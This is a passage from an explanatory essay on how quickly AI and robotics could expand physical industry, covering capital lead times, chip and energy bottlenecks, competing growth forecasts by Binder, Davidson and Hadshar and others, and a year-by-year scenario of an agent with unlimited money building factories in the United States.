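The problem would not arise immediately, because companies already know of many undeveloped deposits, though most of the large copper ones still need feasibility studies. After several doublings, geologists would have to find and test deposits much faster than now, or manufacturers would have to use more common metals. Binder accounts for poorer ores by assuming that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need two to three times as much capital, with smaller increases for iron and other ores, and finds that this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.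 His calculation includes the cost of the metal but not the years it takes to find it.

### What an average lag hides

Averages understate the effect of a few very slow items. If different kinds of capital have different lags, the growth formula becomes

a = g × (w₁ × e^(gL₁) + w₂ × e^(gL₂) + …),

where w₁ is the share of the capital stock that has the lag L₁, and so on. The exponentials mean that a long lag costs far more than several short ones that add up to the same time.

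Suppose that *a* is 0.8, that 95% of the capital takes three months to build and that the other 5% takes ten years (the shares are invented). The average lag is about nine months. With that average, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 15 months, but the full formula gives 25 months. The slow 5% takes up more than half of all investment because the economy has to pay for it ten years ahead, when the economy is much smaller.

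Binder's third part replaced two lags with a separate one for each industry, and the growth rate rose only from 0.63 to 0.68. This is reassuring about his method, but it doesn't test the effect of very slow items, because his lags for advanced AI are all short. He starts from a year for ships and nine to 12 months for aircraft, then shortens the physical work to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated.

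Something that is slow to build can hold back growth only if the economy can't do without it. Data-centre companies that can't get a large gas turbine buy piston engines instead, and an electricity company that can't wait for a reactor can build solar farms. Binder's model leaves out most such substitutes, so it is too pessimistic in this respect. Advanced computer chips are the most likely to hold back growth, because their production takes years to expand and they have no good replacement.

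### The dispute over chips

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, a major upgrade to a chip factory takes two years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, of the ways AI could help improve AI, chip production probably has the longest delay.

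A reader of Binder's first post raised this problem. He had thought that cutting-edge chips could be the main limit on how fast physical capital doubles, and that doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult, but that this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast expansion. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could offset longer lead times with a larger chip industry.

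For an economy that is already growing steadily, the formula supports his view. A chip factory that takes five years to build has a lag of about two and a half years. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, that lag multiplies the burden of the factory's cost by e^(0.59 × 2.5), or about 4.4. If chip factories were 1% of the capital stock (an invented share), they would weigh on growth as much as an ordinary industry with a share of about 4%, which would be manageable.

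The reader wasn't persuaded that more spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter distinguished the most advanced chips from simpler ones. The advanced ones need lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML has sold these commercially. Simpler chips would be much easier to make in larger numbers, though AI systems might run less efficiently on them.

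Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables could miss a bottleneck within a larger industry. He added that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, it could slow growth considerably, though he expected costs to fall quickly. His case will remain weakest for the early years until someone models the lithography machines and their suppliers separately.

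Other forecasts of slow growth in chip production assume much less automation. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect shortages of skilled people to limit the industry until 2034, although they still consider a significant expansion plausible. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers an AI that does all digital office work ten times faster than people, while human workers still build and test chip factories. Neither forecast contradicts Binder's long-run rate, because he assumes machines have already replaced those workers. But they suggest that chip production could grow slowly if AI can do office work several years before robots can build factories.

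### What else the model leaves out

A new plant in Binder's first model works at full capacity as soon as its lag ends. In practice, a plant whose output rises steadily loses half of its full production during the ramp-up, so a one-year ramp-up has much the same effect as adding six months to every lag. Binder's results suggest that this would lower growth from 0.66 to a little under 0.54 and lengthen the doubling time from about 13 months to 16. The third part of his work adds start-up delays for 19 industries, including metals, chemicals and chips, but shortens them to about a third of their present length. Such short delays are believable for a plant that engineers have built many times, but not for the first of its kind.

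Input-output tables leave out land, because they record what industries buy from one another and no industry produces land. This would hardly matter at first, since even twice as much industry would occupy a small part of most countries. But at Binder's rate, industry would double ten times in about 12 years and would then need about 1,000 times as many sites, unless engineers found ways to produce more on each one.

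Energy would be a problem sooner. Binder finds that oil would run short after the economy had grown a few times larger, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Before accounting for lags, an economy that ran on solar power with four hours of batteries would grow at 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Longer storage needs more capital, so the solar growth rate would be below 0.45 unless batteries became much cheaper.

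Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move to those tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if the workers can learn the tasks, and retraining most of a country's workers for a few remaining jobs would probably take years, although those jobs would also be the most profitable to automate next.

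The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* challenges earlier forecasts that rely on the "AK" model, in which output rises in proportion to capital. Binder's calculation has the same property, because doubling every input always doubles output. His version is easier to check because it lists what each industry needs, but the proportion would still no longer hold once the economy ran short of something it couldn't make.

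Politics could delay growth more than any of these. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the use of robots but doubts it could stop them. If one American state banned automated factories, investors could build them in another. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years after its rival would have only a quarter of the rival's output, so governments would have a strong reason not to fall behind.

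This argument gives more reason to doubt a permanent ban than to doubt long delays. Governments have had good reasons to want copper and transmission lines for decades, yet the Resolution mine has no investment decision after 31 years, and the SunZia line took 18 years. Governments may act faster once they see a rival's industry doubling every year, but the first factories, mines and power lines would have to be built before anyone had seen such growth.

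Binder, interviewed in Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), calculates how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work and governments let companies build. He doesn't estimate the probability of either condition. A reader who reposted the interview fairly commented that his analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

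## How quickly could a single agent expand physical industry?

A company or government with unlimited money could buy control of a great deal of industry within a year, but would need about three years to open its first large new factories in the United States. Nuclear reactors and mines at newly discovered deposits would take at least five or six years, and often far longer. Some researchers expect AI and robots to shorten these times until industry doubles every year or faster, while others expect suppliers, laws and organisations to keep growth much slower.

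### Moving capacity without adding any

A single buyer can get equipment sooner by moving ahead in the queue, but this doesn't speed up production for the world as a whole. The transformer factory with 120 units on order delivers 40 a year, so a new customer would normally wait three years or more. If a rich customer pays to have 20 transformers made first, it receives them within six months. Every other customer waits six months longer, and the factory still delivers 40 transformers that year.

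An agent can move capacity to itself in four main ways.

| Method | Documented example | Effect on total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Outbidding others | Data-centre operators are now a fifth of GE Vernova's gas-equipment customers, while its price per kilowatt has risen by nearly half in a year | Output is still about 20 GW a year |
| Buying plants | GE Vernova agreed to buy the equipment maker Trench for $9 billion | None, unless the new owner expands production |
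| Reserving slots | GE Vernova's customers had ordered or reserved 116 GW of turbines by mid-2026 | None at first, and newcomers wait until 2031 |
| Commanding priority | The US navy needed the available turbines in the Second World War, so Liberty ships got piston engines | No extra turbines, and slower cargo ships |

These methods work best for an agent that is small compared with the market. Even a buyer who took every turbine GE Vernova made would receive only about 20 GW in the first year. A state that already controls most of its country's industry has few other buyers to displace, so it faces nearly the same limits as the whole economy.

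High bids can eventually raise output. Binder expects that if AI could do all human work, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and owners of idle factories would restart them. Output can rise this way only where factories are idle, as they were in the United States in 1940. Turbine makers today have no spare capacity.

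### Shortening one's own path

An agent can also change what it builds or when it places orders. Each choice has a drawback, and most give rivals a clue about the agent's plans.

| Choice | Time saved | Cost | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a factory | 12 to 15 months at Ford's Louisville plant, compared with two to three years for most new plants | No output during the work | Layoffs, and products that go off sale |
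| Using equipment that is quick to install | Gas engines avoid a turbine wait that lasts until 2031 | About a third more fuel | Permits and satellite images |
| Substituting materials | Aluminium windings avoid a copper shortage | Thicker windings and a new design | Little, unless suppliers talk |
| Keeping stockpiles | Stored bushings avoid a two-year wait | Interest, storage and parts that may never fit | Unusual purchases and rising prices |
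| Ordering before the need is certain | 12 months in the earlier example of a plant waiting for a transformer | A lost deposit if the project fails | A growing order book |

Ordering equipment before a permit arrives is often worth the risk. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each month of delay costs a company $10 million and that ordering a transformer early saves 12 months. The early order is worth $120 million if the project goes ahead, and the company loses a $10 million deposit if it doesn't. Even if the project has only a one-in-ten chance, the company should order early, because the expected gain is $12 million and the expected loss is $9 million. But if every company reasons this way, they will fill the queue with orders, many of which they will later cancel.

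Large transformers are hard to stockpile because they are custom-designed, but an agent planning 50 identical plants could order one design for all of them and send each unit to whichever site was ready first. The agent would lose some efficiency at sites that the design didn't suit.

Secrecy also slows expansion. Analysts already use satellite images and permits to follow data-centre construction, so hiding a large site is difficult. An agent could hide its orders by splitting them among several companies, but none of those companies could promise a turbine maker the huge long-term order that might persuade it to build another factory.

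### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar make the most detailed argument that AI could go far beyond these methods, in a 2025 paper they describe as a rough research note. They assume AI can do office and research work as well as the best people, and ask what would then happen to physical production. They expect growth in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time, redesigns factory processes and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could multiply physical output by about ten:

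2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12.

They round this down. The first factor comes from studies in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The second comes from studies of firms, in which a rise of two standard deviations multiplied productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. The third is based on the assumption that many office workers take manual jobs once AI can do their old ones.

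According to the online summary of Davidson and Hadshar's argument, the tenfold increase could come within a few years, but they give no calculation to support this. They note that the timing would depend on regulation and how quickly people adapt. A reader, David Manheim, objected that they assume workers' productivity is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times more productive than the rest, the gain could be larger.

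The tenfold estimate is more likely too high than too low, though, because it leaves out equipment and materials. A well-run firm can buy more steel than its competitors, but all firms together can't use ten times as much steel until someone builds more mines, mills and power plants. The third factor also requires doubling the number of manual workers, which is possible only in a country where at least half the workforce has other jobs.

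### Why robots might double every year

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would then double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. By "robots" they mean all the machines an automated economy needs, not just humanoids.

Their preferred method compares what factories make with what factories cost. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper prints both figures as billions). If all of that output were new factories and machines, replacing the original stock would take about two years (5.4 / 2.6). They think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, and that running day and night would make up for the cost of labour, so they estimate a year or less.

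That division ignores that new factories can start contributing before the first two years are over, which shortens the doubling time to about 17 months. It also ignores construction delays, which lengthen it again. With an average lag of one year, the growth formula from the previous section gives a doubling time of two years. If AI makes factories two to four times as productive, the same formula gives 10 to 15 months, so doubling in about a year is still possible with a realistic construction lag.

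More seriously, the calculation counts only manufacturing capital. Robot factories also need mines, power plants and railways, many of which cost more than factories per dollar of yearly output. Binder's model includes those industries and still gives a long-run doubling time of 14 months, but electricity output in the model takes about four years to double the first time.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works 24 hours a day, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

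They then lengthen that estimate because today's robot prices include only a small share of the cost of a factory. If an owner normally spreads that cost over ten years, recovering it in one year makes the share ten times as large. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These costs raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one. They give this method less weight, and their appendix ends with a more cautious initial doubling time of "a few years".

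All these estimates assume that owners reinvest all their output. Davidson pointed out in the online discussion that only about 20% of today's output goes into investment, and that doubling would take five times as long if that share didn't change.

### How the doubling time could keep falling

In the third stage, very small machines build other machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up well before then because manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In data from other industries, costs halve after about one to ten doublings of production. They expect the growth rate of the robot population to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

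Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots. All later doublings together would take no more than another nine months, however many there were, so the formula has to fail at some point.

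Davidson and Hadshar use animals to judge how fast the final stage could be. Fruit flies can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each used as much energy as a human body, which is a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. Extending the learning rates over that increase gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second. The fastest result is so implausible that the others are doubtful too.

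Readers disagreed about whether energy limits how fast industry can grow. One argued that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than every one to four years, because a solar panel takes that long to generate the energy needed to make another. But new panels start generating as soon as they are installed, so the limit for the best panels is closer to eight months if all their energy goes into making more panels, or about 17 months if half does. Another reader replied that better technology could remove this limit, since some plant species can double in days.

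Another reader thought a superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings to halve the cost. Davidson answered that learning ten times as much from each robot would be a one-time gain, because the factories would reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion and then improve at the old pace. He later accepted that AI might also keep finding improvements after human engineers had run out of ideas. Nobody has data on this because no industry has had superhuman engineers.

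### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Davidson and Hadshar think a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Davidson explains how the economic advantage could arise in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The larger of two economies keeps the same share of their combined output if both grow at the same steady rate, but its share rises if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger.

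For example, suppose one country starts with 60% of output and its rival with 40%, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its own size. When the larger country has grown fivefold, it has 78% of the total. When it has grown twentyfold, it has 92%, without having attacked its rival or taken anything from it.

One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with each other grow as a group, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but he notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Another is that a leader would lack some essential goods, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips, and would grow more slowly while it learned to make them.

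He finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping foreign factories build robots. The government would have to block profitable sales to stop this. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they wouldn't keep up with an economy advancing 100 times faster.

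A single company would find it much harder. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals caught up in AI would have to double its holdings every month to overtake everyone else. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, though he later added that faster AI progress made it more plausible. Doubling yearly would take almost nine years, even if everyone else stopped growing.

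Industry may also grow fastest in a country other than the one that leads in AI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building industry. China's construction of power lines and coal plants suggests this is possible.

### Why others expect slower growth

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They explain in "AI as Normal Technology" that many limits on AI are outside the software, so better software can't remove them. One example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

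Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes four steps: someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, customers adopt it, and organisations and laws change to make use of it. Developers often can't improve the method until they see how people use the product. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took about two decades because developers had to test them on real roads. Construction robots are more like self-driving cars because they also need real-world testing.

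Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how quickly people will use AI, so rapid progress in what AI can do doesn't refute their forecast. They give no building times or growth rates for factories, but the long waits for permits and grid connections support their argument. A single determined agent can still skip part of the process they describe. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory without waiting for other carmakers to change their methods. Their argument is therefore stronger for the whole economy than for one rich company in a country that wants its factory.

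Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He expects the speed of the physical world, missing data and human rules to severely limit them at first, and names building hardware as one of the practical limits. Over time, he expects AI to get around many of these limits, for example by inventing faster kinds of experiment.

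Amodei mentions energy and manufacturing but makes no forecast for either. The closest he comes is a "dream scenario" in which developing countries' economies grow by 20% a year. They would double every 3.8 years, which is very fast by historical standards but much slower than a yearly doubling in the number of robots.

One reader complained that Amodei gave no curve for energy or industrial production. The reader expected energy production to rise more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI overtook top human experts in 2027 and people chose to go as fast as possible. That would take about 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months, starting from an industry that is already enormous. In reply to another criticism, an Anthropic employee said that such speeds might be possible, but that most people probably wouldn't want so much change so quickly.

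Neither Amodei nor Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have replied to Davidson and Hadshar. The closest thing to a reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's short response to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-growth scenario *AI 2027*. They wrote that an AI able to improve itself would still face the same external obstacles, but declined to answer him point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other.

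### Starting today with unlimited money

Suppose an agent with unlimited money and excellent planning starts in the United States in December 2026. It obeys the law, employs human workers and begins every project at once. An AI system can't own a factory or hold a permit, so it would have to work through a company or government and face the same waits.

| Date | What could be running | Measured times | Assumptions |
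|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 (1 year) | Plants the agent has bought, a restarted mine, batteries, some solar farms | Mountain Pass mine: under a year. Batteries: 6 to 12 months. Solar farms: 8 to 18 months | Owners sell quickly, and the sites already have permits and grid connections |
| December 2029 (3 years) | New factories of familiar types, large data centres, an approved copper mine | Large factories: 28 months. Data centres: 1 to 2 years. Copper mine construction: 2.4 years | Design and permits take six months, and the mine's studies are finished |
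| December 2031 (5 years) | A transformer factory, an expanded copper mine, about half of the solar farms that need new grid connections | Transformer factories and mine expansions: 3 to 4 years. New grid connections: about 5 years | The agent finds trained workers, and waits get no longer |
| December 2036 (10 years) | Gas plants with turbines reserved now, reactors in China, a few newly discovered mines | Chinese reactors: 5 to 7 years. Fastest mines: 6 years | China agrees to the reactors, and the agent searches for many deposits at once |

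Most of what the agent controls after one year already existed and belonged to someone else. Most of its own new factories open in the third year. Large transformers ordered today would arrive around the middle of 2029, just in time for many of those factories. The agent could get a gas turbine before 2031 by buying another customer's slot, but that customer would have to wait.

By Epoch AI's estimate, an advanced chip factory might also be ready by the end of 2031, though one late machine could delay it beyond then.

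Some projects would take more than ten years. A typical copper deposit discovered today would start producing around 2042. An American reactor that took as long as Vogtle 3, counting from its first application, would open in about 2043, and a power line as slow as SunZia would open at the end of 2044. The agent could avoid some of these waits by buying projects that other companies had already started, or by building in a country with faster approvals.

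The table doesn't include factories that build more factories. If the first ones open after three years and the agent's capacity then doubles every year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect with full automation, its capacity would be 128 times as large by the end of 2036. It would be about seven times as large if each doubling takes two and a half years, and only 1.6 times as large if each takes ten. The measured times can't show which doubling time is right, because they all come from plants that people built.
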